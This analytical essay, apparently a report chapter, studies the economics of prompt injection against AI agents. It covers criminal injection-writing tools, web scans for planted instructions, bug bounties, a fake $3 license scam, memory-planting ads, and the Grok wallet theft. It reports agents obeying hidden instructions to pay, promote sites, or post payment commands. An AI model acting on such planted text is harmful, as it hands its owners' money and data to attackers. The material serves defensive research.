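In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that criminals on closed forums were advertising programs that write indirect prompt injections, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The programs generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. They often hide the injection in text that an agent reads but a person won't notice, such as white letters on a white background.

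The calendar invitations avoid the click that phishing normally needs. Some calendars add an invitation before its recipient accepts it, so an agent that summarizes the day's meetings may read the attacker's instructions. Antivirus programs found nothing wrong with a sample PDF, since it contained no malicious code, but the PDFs look less dependable than the invitations because Proofpoint wasn't sure that an agent would process text from the part of the file where the seller had put it.

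All of Proofpoint's examples try to steal files or passwords, and none orders a payment. This makes sense for a seller who wants many customers, because few agents can spend money yet and stolen passwords already have buyers. Stolen files are harder to sell, though a marketplace called Leak Bazaar may help. According to Sophos' *AI in the underground*, the marketplace's operators announced in March 2026 that they would use machine learning to sort stolen company data, discard worthless system files and let buyers pay for only the parts they want. If this works, it would provide part of what attackers now lack for turning a hijacked mailbox into income.

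There is little sign so far that the hijacking tools have earned anyone money. Proofpoint told Cybersecurity Dive that it had seen criminals exploring and testing but had no evidence of specific attacks with the tools. It speculates that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. It expects more of them to attack AI systems as the number of worthwhile targets grows.

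The price fits this guess, because $150 a month can't be what holds criminals back. In the hypothetical attack on agents with wallets, a month's subscription would pay for itself after about 152 agents, so giving up income from phishing would be a much bigger obstacle. But attacks would be just as rare if the tools seldom worked, or if the agents they reached had nothing worth stealing. The tools seem mainly to help buyers hide and deliver an injection, whereas the attackers in the laboratory experiments spent their money finding text that a particular model would follow.

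### AI services for criminals

Other sellers offer AI that does some of the attacker's work. The first two prices below come from Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026). The third comes from the security company Group-IB, as reported in *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent AI crime ops*. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports the last, an average calculated by the security company Flashpoint.

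| Offer | Price |
|---|---|
| APEX AI, which plans attacks and writes code | $100 a month |
| MessiahGPT, a chatbot without restrictions | 50 free queries, then from $8 a month |
| Similar chatbots from several other sellers | From $30 a month |
| Access to a system that someone has already broken into | $439 |

One advertisement for APEX AI promises that a customer who enters a company's web domain will get a complete plan for infecting the company with ransomware, including the exact commands. Trellix could not verify this claim. Cybersecurity Dive's account of the research says that a beginner can now carry out such an attack with a single prompt. The advertisement that gives the $100 price may come from a related seller and is more modest. It calls the product "a tool, not a wizard" and warns that serious work takes skill.

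Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) gives a wider price range, from a few dozen dollars for basic access to thousands for professional systems. It adds that many criminals instead use free tools or stolen accounts with mainstream AI companies. This competition limits what sellers can charge, so AI may be worth more to a criminal than a price of $8 a month suggests.

The market for chatbots built for crime still looks small. Group-IB counted more than 1,000 users across several sellers. If 1,000 users each paid the minimum of $30 a month, the sellers would together collect $30,000 a month, which is half of a typical ransom payment.

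The average price of access to hacked systems has fallen by 69%, which Flashpoint attributes to automated tools. The earlier average must have been about $1,400, so a buyer now saves nearly $1,000. For a ransomware gang that takes in an average of $17,280 per victim, as calculated earlier, that saving is less than 6% of its income. The average could also have fallen because sellers were offering access to smaller or poorer companies.

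Some services could help with cashing out, which probably matters more. Rapid7 describes sellers who fake selfies, documents and video calls so that criminals can pass the identity checks for opening an account. Criminals can then use the accounts to launder money. This would ease the shortage of money mules, at least until the banks froze the accounts.

### Why an advertised tool may not work

Someone who buys a criminal tool can't sue a dishonest seller, and often can't judge the tool before paying. Herley and Florêncio argue that underground markets suffer badly from this problem. Suppose a working hijacking tool would earn its user $1,000 a month, but only 15% of the advertised tools work. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay at most $150. At that price, a seller whose tool works may prefer to use it alone or share it with a few trusted partners, which raises the proportion of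 bad tools on the open market. A tool priced at $150 could therefore be worthless, or it could be valuable but not trusted by buyers.

The creator of WormGPT, the best-known brand of criminal chatbot, shut it down in August 2023, but others still sell products under the name. Rapid7 found that these products share no code with the original and are often thin layers over commercial models such as Grok. Rapid7 calls some smaller brands "scam-of-the-month" services. Sophos describes a seller who added a connection to Claude to promote an updated version of Cobalt Strike, an established hacking tool.

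Forums can limit fraud by publishing reviews and settling disputes. Sophos found that the developer of APEX AI had faced several complaints, all apparently resolved. Free trials also help with chatbots, because a buyer can see at once whether the chatbot answers a forbidden question. They would help less with a hijacking tool. The buyer could test it on their own copy of an agent, but wouldn't learn how often it works on strangers' agents, which have different settings and tasks.

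### What criminals talk about

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the broadest study of criminals' own discussions. The researchers searched a large archive of cybercrime forums for AI-related terms and kept 97,895 threads, dated from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to December 10, 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and read about 3,200 closely.

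Hughes and colleagues named their paper after two possible futures. In the "stand-alone complex", agents replace most of a criminal gang, so one person can run the whole business. In "vibercrime", AI helps people write code and brings in more beginners, but the business stays much the same. The researchers found traces of both, but no large change in how cybercrime works.

AI mostly helped people who were already running large schemes with tiny profits. They used it to fill websites with text for advertising revenue, write e-books and chat with romance scam victims. Some schemes made only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work. Skilled programmers used AI to save time on ordinary coding. Beginners gained little because they couldn't correct its mistakes and could already get ready-made scripts.

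Chatbots sold specifically for crime attracted a lot of curiosity but few reports of success. People who said they had developed one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot built on a free model, and that anyone could do as well by getting around ChatGPT's restrictions. After late 2024, however, users complained that methods for getting around the restrictions on mainstream models usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that such restrictions add enough cost and trouble to discourage large-scale abuse, even though determined criminals still get past them.

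The researchers found no discussion of practical ways to exploit companies' use of language models, apart from minor talk about badly secured websites built with AI's help. One user in late 2025 hesitated to launch an attack without knowing whether bots would process the material or just copy it. If the attack was aimed at AI systems, as the wording suggests, the user didn't know the success rate, p, in the profit formula. A criminal who can't estimate p has less reason to pay for the attack.

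Users showed more practical interest in what chatbots recommend. They shared ways to make chatbots mention their brands, such as getting people to discuss a product on Reddit. One user claimed to own more than 30% of the sources a chatbot drew on to answer questions about a niche subject, but had not yet gained any extra visitors from it. People who manipulate search results already have websites, fake accounts and something to sell. Influencing chatbots' recommendations would take them little new work, so the work-averse model suggests they will do it before they learn to steal from wallets.

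The study first appeared in March 2026 and included no data from that year. Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to July 10, 2026, read another 575 threads, and kept their main conclusion. By then, criminals had widely adopted Claude for ordinary coding, but beginners still struggled, and many people who finished a program with AI's help couldn't make money from it. They also saw more scams in which sellers charged for access to Claude that they didn't have.

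The new data end in the month when Proofpoint reported the hijacking tools, so they can't show whether the tools caught on. The study covers forums that anyone can join, while Proofpoint found the tools advertised on closed ones. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were greatly changing cybercrime, guides and services would also have appeared in the open. This argument is good for methods that people can profitably sell or teach, but weaker for a method of hijacking agents, because its inventor has a reason to keep it secret: developers may block it once it becomes widely known.

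### Security companies that see faster adoption

Several security companies describe a faster change. Flashpoint says criminals now use AI in their daily work, and found mentions of criminal AI tools in more than 22 million posts from the first half of 2026. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, counted 38 posts about AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, according to CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026).

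These companies sell defenses, so they benefit when customers think the threat is growing, a point Hughes and colleagues make about industry reports in general. This is a reason to check the companies' evidence rather than ignore it. The companies also don't all agree. Proofpoint says that criminals have turned to AI targets less than many security leaders expected. Rapid7 finds criminals slow to adopt fully autonomous hacking, and ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* says that most prefer existing models to ones made specially for crime.

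Post counts are a poor measure of use. A few sellers can repeat one advertisement hundreds of times, and a popular news story can start thousands of conversations. Halcyon's count rose 39-fold in two months, which is probably much faster than criminals changed how they work. Flashpoint found 22 million posts in six months, about a fifth as many as in the whole archive Hughes and colleagues used, which covers more than 15 years. Flashpoint evidently searched far more widely, including in encrypted channels.

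However, the forum study's data suggest that talk about AI has accelerated. The original sample averaged about 2,600 threads a month. The extended sample adds seven months and 77,395 threads, or about 11,000 threads a month. Some of that increase may come from changes in which forums the archive covered.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as adoption. Both sides think criminals use AI to write messages and code, but Hughes and colleagues look for a change in the structure of the business and mostly don't find one. Flashpoint adds that many criminals have moved their AI tools onto private systems. If so, researchers who read open forums would miss those tools, but outsiders would also have trouble checking the claim.

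### What companies pay for reports of hijacking

Legal prices are easier to verify because companies publish their rules and some of their payments. Google started a separate reward program for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program excludes prompt injection, but heise online's *Google* explains that an injection qualifies if the victim can't see it and it changes the victim's account. Making a model obey a stranger therefore doesn't earn a reward unless it harms a user.

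OpenAI (2026) launched a similar program in March 2026 that covers agents hijacked through text from third parties. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the maximum reward. Researchers can also win money at Pwn2Own, a contest to break into products in front of judges. The table includes prizes that Childs (2026) lists in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* for attacks on coding agents at the contest's Berlin event in May 2026. It also includes the smaller Google rewards from Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

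| Type of harm | Payer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a victim's account or data | Google | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Leaking sensitive data | Google | Up to $15,000 |
| Helping with phishing, or stealing a model | Google | Up to $5,000 |
| Hijacking an agent through outside text | OpenAI | Up to $7,500 |
| Breaking into a coding agent | Pwn2Own Berlin | $10,000–$40,000 |

Typical rewards are well below the maximum. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, Google paid over $400,000 for more than 70 reports on its AI products at an invitation-only event in April 2025, or roughly $5,700 per report. A similar event for its cloud services paid about $12,300 per report. Across all its programs, Google paid over $17 million that year.

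OpenAI rewards reports of an attack only if it works at least half the time. The rule makes reports easier to confirm, but it excludes attacks that a thief could profit from. The hypothetical wallet attack succeeds only 2% of the time, so it would not qualify, but a criminal who used it on 100,000 agents would make about $79,000 after development costs.

At Pwn2Own, researchers broke into all three coding agents offered as targets. One team earned $40,000 for a flaw in OpenAI's Codex. VPNCentral's *Microsoft Exchange, Windows 11, and Cursor zero-days hit Pwn2Own Berlin Day 2* reports prizes of $30,000 and $15,000 for attacks on Cursor. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) lists a $40,000 prize for Claude Code. But Childs lists three successful attacks that earned only $20,000 each because they used flaws someone had already reported.

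The largest prizes went to attacks on older kinds of software. One team earned $175,000 for escaping the protections of the Edge browser, and another won $200,000 for breaking into VMware ESXi, which runs many virtual computers on one machine. Childs gives a total of $1,298,250 for 47 new flaws, an average of about $27,600 per flaw. The largest prize for attacking a coding agent was above that average but only a fifth of the highest prize overall.

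A prize five times as large doesn't make ESXi five times as attractive to a criminal, because contest prizes also have to cover the researchers' work, and well-defended products take more work to attack. A criminal might prefer the $40,000 target if it is much easier to break and also gives control of a computer. In Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), a researcher for the contest's organizer notes that several teams found similar flaws in the coding agents, which the article attributes to overly powerful developer tools and to agents that ask users to accept risks they can't judge. The flaws were still confidential when the article appeared, so it is unclear how many attacks involved prompt injection.

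### The wallet flaw that earned $2,000

In February 2026, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched wallets for AI agents. Thirteen days later, a researcher known as x402warden reported a flaw in AgentKit, Coinbase's software for building agents that handle cryptocurrency. *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that a malicious instruction could make an agent send cryptocurrency to an attacker without anyone confirming the payment. The researcher demonstrated this with tiny amounts on a test network. Coinbase confirmed the flaw, rated it Medium severity and paid $2,000.

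The researcher thought the rating was too low because the damage could extend well beyond one payment. The same weakness could make an agent give an attacker permission to take almost unlimited amounts of certain tokens, or run actions on other computers.

There are also arguments for a lower rating. The published test put the malicious instruction in the message that the agent's own user would normally write, whereas a thief would first have to get it into something a stranger's agent reads. The test also used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might refuse. Both arguments would be much weaker if developers built agents that read public messages and ran them on cheap models.

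Coinbase's $2,000 reward was small compared with what a thief might take. At the $50 per hijacked wallet in the invented example, a thief whose attack always worked would match the reward after emptying 40 wallets. At a 2% success rate, the thief would need to reach about 2,020 agents. That was possible in February 2026 only if enough such agents existed and accepted text from strangers. A thief would also risk arrest, while the researcher got public credit and could report the next flaw to the same company.

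### Why bounties change

Bounties can fall even when a flaw is worth as much to criminals as before. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that Google cut some rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser to a tenth of what they were, and began phasing out certain bonuses after a surge of reports written with AI's help. Google still pays up to $250,000 for a complete attack on the browser and expects its total spending on rewards to rise. SecurityWeek also reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, a separate program, stopped accepting new reports because it was receiving so many from AI-assisted research.

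When reports become plentiful, a company can pay less for each one and still learn of as many flaws. But a lower bounty reduces what a criminal gives up by not reporting a flaw. For the flaws that an agent found in the *BountyBench* experiment, a tenfold cut would lower the average reward from $744 to about $74, so a criminal could steal much less and still make more than by reporting them. If many honest researchers are finding the same flaws, though, the company can fix them sooner, which leaves criminals less time to use them.

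## Scans of the web for text aimed at agents

Anyone can publish a web page containing instructions for AI agents, and researchers have searched billions of pages to find out who does. They mostly found pranks, protests against the copying of web content, and advertising. They also found a few attempts to take money, but have not confirmed that any agent paid.

### Google's search of the public web

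Google's researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. False alarms were the main difficulty, because typical injection phrases appear most often in research papers and articles about prompt injection. The researchers first searched for pages with such phrases. A Gemini model then read these pages, judged what the suspicious text was for, and checked whether it fit the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

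The examples below come from Google's post, except for the details of the real estate and data theft cases, which come from Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmless pranks | Changing the AI's tone of voice |
| Helpful guidance | Adding useful context to a summary |
| Search promotion | Calling one company the best real estate firm in Delaware and Maryland |
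| Keeping AI away | Luring it to a page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | Emailing out system files and login keys |
| Destruction | Deleting the user's files |

The last two categories, which Google counts as malicious, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so it is hard to tell how meaningful this growth is. It could easily be chance if the number of cases rose from 25 to 33, but not if it rose from 1,000 to 1,320.

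The malicious instructions were crude. Security researchers had published better ways to steal data in 2025, but Google saw little sign that anyone was using them. Google's explanation is that attacks used to be difficult and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out the attacker's orders reliably. In terms of the profit formula, F was high and p was low. Google expects more attacks partly because newer AI systems are more capable, which makes them more valuable to hijack.

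Another possibility is that criminals plant their instructions where Google didn't look. Common Crawl skips pages behind logins and sites that forbid automated copying, so the scan missed most social media. It also didn't cover private email or calendar invitations, where the hijacking tools sold on criminal forums deliver many of their injections. The scan therefore provides decent evidence about ordinary public pages but very little about mailboxes.

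### How many instructions, and for what

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) provides the counts that Google left out. The three researchers and a colleague searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of instructions aimed at AI. After manual checks, they confirmed such instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Two services that scan internet-connected servers supplied more cases, bringing the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 sites.

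| Apparent aim | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly with nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Some instructions have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. Instructions for promotion outnumber those for data theft by 117 to one, but the ratio is 14 to one when counted by site. The number of sites gives a better idea of how many people are involved, since one site can repeat the same text on hundreds of pages.

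Khodayari and colleagues have no category for payments. Their search could have missed requests for money, because it could find only familiar English phrases, and a site can show an instruction to AI agents while showing a clean page to everyone else. Many of the instructions also date from a time when far fewer agents could pay for anything. About two thirds of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already contained an injection then.

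Models rarely obeyed the planted instructions. The researchers chose 100 of the instructions and asked 13 models to summarize the pages they came from, with each page presented in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models that received only the plain text of a page obeyed in 8% of trials, while commercial models such as GPT obeyed in five of 800 trials across all formats. None of the models had tools, so the experiment tested whether the instructions changed a summary, not whether an agent would act on them.

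The rate is probably low partly because 99% of the 15,387 instructions tell the model to drop its task and do something else, which developers have trained models to resist. Instructions that fit the task are harder to recognize. Similarly, false news fooled trading agents far more often than ordinary injections did.

### Requests for money and a scam advertisement

Security companies that look for malicious pages find a larger share of serious attacks. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, sorted its detections by the attacker's aim in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). Of these, 28.6% aimed to produce nonsense output, 14.2% to destroy data, 9.5% to get past automated content checks, and 6.2% to make unauthorized payments. In the broader scan by Khodayari and colleagues, destructive commands made up about 1% of cases. The two groups collected their cases in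 different ways, and neither figure measures how likely an agent is to encounter such a page.

Unit 42's most commercial example is an advertisement for "military glasses", with a fake discount and made-up customer comments. The page contained 24 injections, most of them hidden from human readers, telling an automated advertising checker to approve the ad. Adding more injections took the scammer almost no effort, and only one had to work. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this fooled a checker in actual use.

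The idea still makes economic sense. The scammer already has a product page, a checkout and a way to collect money from shoppers, and needs only an approved advertisement. The checker is worth hijacking even if it has no access to money, because a single wrong approval could show the scam to thousands of people.

Four of the 12 cases that Unit 42 describes in detail tried to make an agent pay. They involved a subscription, a donation, a $45 pair of running shoes and a $5,000 transfer through PayPal. The security company Forcepoint published another ten cases in April 2026. The table groups the aims of these ten cases, as described by Sewani in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*.

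| Aim | Cases |
|---|---|
| Making the AI refuse to answer, or changing what it writes | 3 |
| Sending money | 2 |
| Promoting a person or website | 2 |
| Obtaining a secret key, or opening an administrator's page | 2 |
| Deleting files | 1 |

These lists overlap, so adding them up would count some cases twice. The $5,000 request appears in both Unit 42's list and Forcepoint's, and the running-shoe site appeared again in a third company's report in July.

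Sewani considers the $5,000 request a serious attack because it specifies the amount, the recipient and every step. But it would be a poor way to steal, because few owners would let an agent spend $5,000 without asking, those who did would probably notice the payment, and PayPal could freeze the recipient's account.

Sewani also thinks the repeated wording across sites suggests organized tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Copying could explain much of the repetition. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, and the most common one, found on 373 sites, is only an instruction to return random numbers, which would gain a thief nothing.

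### The $3 license

The clearest attempt to profit from agents involved a much smaller sum. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report from the security company Zscaler, describes a website that posed as the manual for some Python software. Its operator filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming error might find it. In hidden text, the operator told the agent that the error came from a missing license, which it could buy for $3. The site accepted card payments through Stripe or about 0.0012 of the cryptocurrency ether. Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency got a fake license key.

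Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could browse and make simulated payments, with no spending limit. It ran the agent on 26 models, and four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. This is a much higher rate than in the summarizing experiment, although one scam page is a very small sample. The request was also more plausible, since programmers sometimes have to buy licenses.

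Suppose that agents' visits to the page were spread evenly over the 26 models, and that the operator kept all the money. An average visit would earn 3 × 4/26 dollars, or about 46 cents. An operator who had paid $150 for a month's use of a hijacking tool would recover the price after

150 / (3 × 4/26) = 325 visits

This illustration uses assumptions that favor the operator. If the models that pay made up only 1% of visits, the operator would need 5,000 visits. If only a tenth of those agents could also spend money, it would need 50,000. Even under the favorable assumptions, a criminal who could instead earn $15,000 from phishing would need about 32,800 visits to earn more from the fake license.

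Asking for $3 helps a thief because the payment would fit under the $10 spending limit that greatly weakened the hypothetical wallet attack, and an owner may never look into such a small charge. Accepting cards is riskier for the operator than accepting ether, because Stripe can close the account and customers can dispute the payment.

The operator doesn't depend on agents either, because the page offers the same fake license to human visitors. Adding the hidden text to an ordinary scam takes little extra work. Zscaler linked the page to nine similar sites, each with a matching software repository, including the running-shoe site that Unit 42 had found in March. Someone evidently kept trying, which suggests that the attempts cost little, whether or not they were profitable. The cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the license price, so there is no evidence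 that an agent ever bought the license.

Zscaler's second case was a copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The copy contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site and rank it first in searches for DeBank. Two of the 26 models judged it legitimate. GPT-5.4 did so when it saw the copy alongside other sources but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it saw the copy alone. No model made this mistake when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison.

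The operator of this page probably hoped that AI systems would send people there and that some of those people would hand over access to their cryptocurrency. The operator didn't ask agents for money. A thief can still use an agent without a wallet if its owner has one and trusts its advice.

### Advertising planted in an assistant's memory

Ordinary companies are also trying to control what AI systems recommend. Microsoft (2026) spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic and found 50 different instructions from 31 companies, one of which sold security products. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. Microsoft says they were all real businesses, not hackers or scammers.

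The instructions were mostly behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens an assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants store such facts and use them in later conversations, so one click could affect a recommendation weeks later. Some companies tried to make the assistant store a complete advertisement, including the product's features.

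This method gets around models' training to put the user's instructions first. The company's text arrives in the box where the user normally types, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as the user's.

A company doesn't need any skill to do this, because free software adds the buttons to a website. The software's promoters describe it as a way to get cited more often in AI answers. Microsoft says the effect varies between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviors others had reported. Microsoft did not measure how often the instructions changed a recommendation or a purchase.

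Companies can also influence an assistant without giving it any instructions. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) investigated Chinese firms that publish large amounts of promotional text where AI systems are likely to find it. Some made up reviews and medical experts, and AI systems recommended one smart bracelet that didn't exist. The trade continued after an exposé on March 15, 2026, and became better known. Many of the firms' customers are small or new brands that can't afford to advertise on large platforms, or sellers of high-margin health products and cosmetics.

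### Why marketers may invest before criminals

A marketer seems to do better than a thief on almost every term of the profit formula. The software is free, so F is little more than the time needed to install it. A customer who follows a planted recommendation pays by card as usual, and the bank has no theft to reverse. The seller doesn't need money mules or launderers, so c is close to 1 apart from refunds and card fees.

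As an invented example, suppose a shop spends $100 of an employee's time adding the button and makes $20 on each extra sale. It recovers the cost after five sales. If one click in 1,000 eventually leads to a sale, that takes 5,000 clicks, which a popular website could get in a few days. If the method failed completely, the shop would lose only $100.

Marketers probably face little legal risk as well. A company that asks agents to remember it as a trusted source is much less likely to face criminal charges than someone who empties a wallet, though regulators might treat a hidden recommendation as deceptive advertising, especially for medical or financial products. The company can also put its own name on the instruction, while a thief has to hide the link between the page and the stolen money.

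The weak point in this argument is the lack of evidence that planted recommendations bring in customers. The Chinese firms that Beijing Youth Daily describes prove their success by asking an AI system about a product before and after their work. If the brand appears in the second answer, they have delivered the basic service, even if nobody buys anything. The forum user who claimed to own over 30% of a chatbot's sources on a subject hadn't gained any visitors. Still, companies often pay for advertising without knowing exactly what it earns, while a thief can quickly see whether money has arrived.

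Criminals can copy whatever works for marketers, and some already use similar methods. The fake DeBank site is one example. Another site, found by Unit 42, impersonated a betting company and included instructions for AI systems to recommend it as the only trusted source.

But scammers may not need to plant hidden instructions. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The chatbots recommended the site in 57% of those answers and warned against it in 9%. The test does not show that hidden instructions caused these results. A scammer whose fake shop already gets free recommendations has little reason to pay for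 hijacking, but that could change if chatbots get better at recognizing fake shops.

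## Incidents in which agents with payment powers lost money

No agent is known to have bought the fake $3 license, but agents with wallets have lost much larger sums in other ways. Few cases are public, and all the well-described ones involve cryptocurrency. Commentators have blamed agents for thefts of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly without showing that an agent moved the money.

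### How a chatbot's reply became a payment order

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. Bankr is a service that trades and sends cryptocurrency on written commands, including some that its agent, Bankrbot, takes from posts on X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok's account had one. Anyone who controlled the account also controlled the money in its wallet. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

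ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that in March 2025, a user asked Grok to name a new cryptocurrency token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB), and Bankr created it. Grok's wallet received a share of the fee on every trade and soon earned more than $500,000.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* uses public posts and the transfer record to reconstruct the four steps of the May 4, 2026 theft.

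1. The attacker gave Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, which widened the wallet's power to make transfers.
2. The attacker sent Grok a message in Morse code on X.
3. Grok posted a translation, which was a payment command addressed to Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot treated the post as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB.

The attacker deleted the original message, so its exact wording is unknown, but the method is clear enough. Grok only translated some text, and Bankrbot obeyed a command written in the format it was built to accept. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a review by the makers of a tool that checks agents' instructions, calls this a confused deputy, meaning a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. The review blames Bankr's rules about who may give orders. Even if xAI had trained Grok to refuse Morse code, an attacker could have looked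 for another way to make it post the same words.

An earlier version of Bankr's agent blocked this route by ignoring Grok's replies, but the developers left out the block when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stronger one.

The membership token matters as much as the translation, because an owner gains little from limiting what an agent may do if a stranger can widen those limits by sending the agent a token.

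### What the thief kept

Reports agree that 3 billion DRB tokens were transferred, but they value them at between about $150,000 and $200,000. BeInCrypto's headline uses the low figure, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* uses the high one. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* gives about $174,000 at the moment of the transfer. The price of a token like DRB changes quickly, so the reports probably valued the tokens at different times.

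None of these figures is the amount the attacker received. The tokens were about 3% of all DRB, and selling so many at once tends to push the price down. Another case from *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* shows how large this effect can be. In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde responded to a stranger's sad story by sending about 52 million of its own tokens. They were worth some $250,000 on paper, but the recipient sold them for about $40,000, or 16% of that. The loss was at least partly an accident, since the stranger had asked for far less. The review attributes the difference to a suspected software error that multiplied the amount by about 1,000.

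Bankr says the attacker returned about 80% of the money taken from Grok's wallet. A group from the DRB community said the attacker offered to return it only after people found out the attacker's personal details. The remaining 20% was still in dispute when BeInCrypto reported the case, but one outlet reported a full return.

If the attacker kept 20% of $174,000, the theft earned about $35,000. The thieves in the five bank thefts described earlier also kept about 20%, but there banks stopped or reversed most of the payments. Here the payment was final, and the attacker gave money back under pressure. Someone who had hidden their identity better might have kept the full amount.

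### The supposed earlier theft

The same wallet may have been an easy target for more than a year. Belkin, who runs a marketing agency, writes in *The risks related to AI Agent Wallets* that a similar attack took $330,000 from it in March 2025 and that Bankr added its block on Grok in response. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* gives the same figure, citing one news outlet, and reports finding no statement from Bankr about the attack.

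Reports from the time explain the block differently. ForkLog says that Bankr cut Grok off after Grok prompted the creation of 17 tokens. Fourteen months before the theft, Bankr's developer explained that Grok wasn't designed to manage a wallet responsibly. The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, records a possible future danger but no actual loss. *Grok’s Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, a newsletter with figures up to March 31, 2025, says that the wallet had earned nearly $1 million and raises concerns about its security, but doesn't mention any theft.

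None of the three accounts mentions a $330,000 theft, though one that large from such a famous wallet would have been hard to leave out. The claim is probably wrong, and without a record of the transfers it is too weak to count.

### Freysa, where every attempt cost money

In November 2024, the creators of an agent called Freysa invited the public to persuade it to hand over a cryptocurrency prize. Freysa had instructions never to release the money. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more, up to a cap of $4,500. The prize received 70% of the fees. After 481 failed attempts by 195 players, the 482nd message won $47,316.05 by misleading Freysa about what its payment function did.

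By these rules,

fee for attempt n = $10 × 1.0078^(n − 1)

The players together paid more than the winner took home. Their fees for 482 attempts add up to about $53,000, or $110 per attempt. The total may have been somewhat higher, because The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* gives the final fee as $449.22, while the formula gives about $420. Players paid in ether, so a change in its dollar price could explain the gap. But the total can't have been more than about $67,600, since 70% of that would account for the entire prize.

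One success in 482 attempts is a rate of 0.21%. At that rate, an attempt at the final prize was worth $98 on average, far less than the $449 it cost. The true rate is uncertain because there was only one success. If the attempts were independent, it could have been as high as about 0.76%, but an attempt would still have been worth only about $360. By the end, the average message cost more than it could be expected to win, though the winner presumably had a better idea than most, and others may have played for fun.

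An ordinary agent could use the same principle by charging strangers to contact it. The fee has to exceed what an attacker expects to gain from each attempt. For the hypothetical agent with a wallet, the expected gain is 99 cents. If the owner also sets a $10 spending limit, it falls to 9 cents, so a ten-cent fee would be enough. The owner could refund the fee to honest senders.

An agent can't charge attackers for the web pages it chooses to read, where indirect prompt injection usually occurs. Attackers can also avoid fees by practicing elsewhere. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa* notes that Freysa's instructions were public, so a player could have tested messages on a copy and paid only to send the most promising one. Freysa's fees also increased the prize for the next attacker, which gave people more reason to attack.

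### An attacker with access to the controls

*Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* reports that AIXBT, an agent that publishes cryptocurrency analysis on X, lost 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, on March 18, 2025. An attacker got into the dashboard that its operators used to give it work and queued two requests, so the attacker did not have to fool the agent into sending the money.

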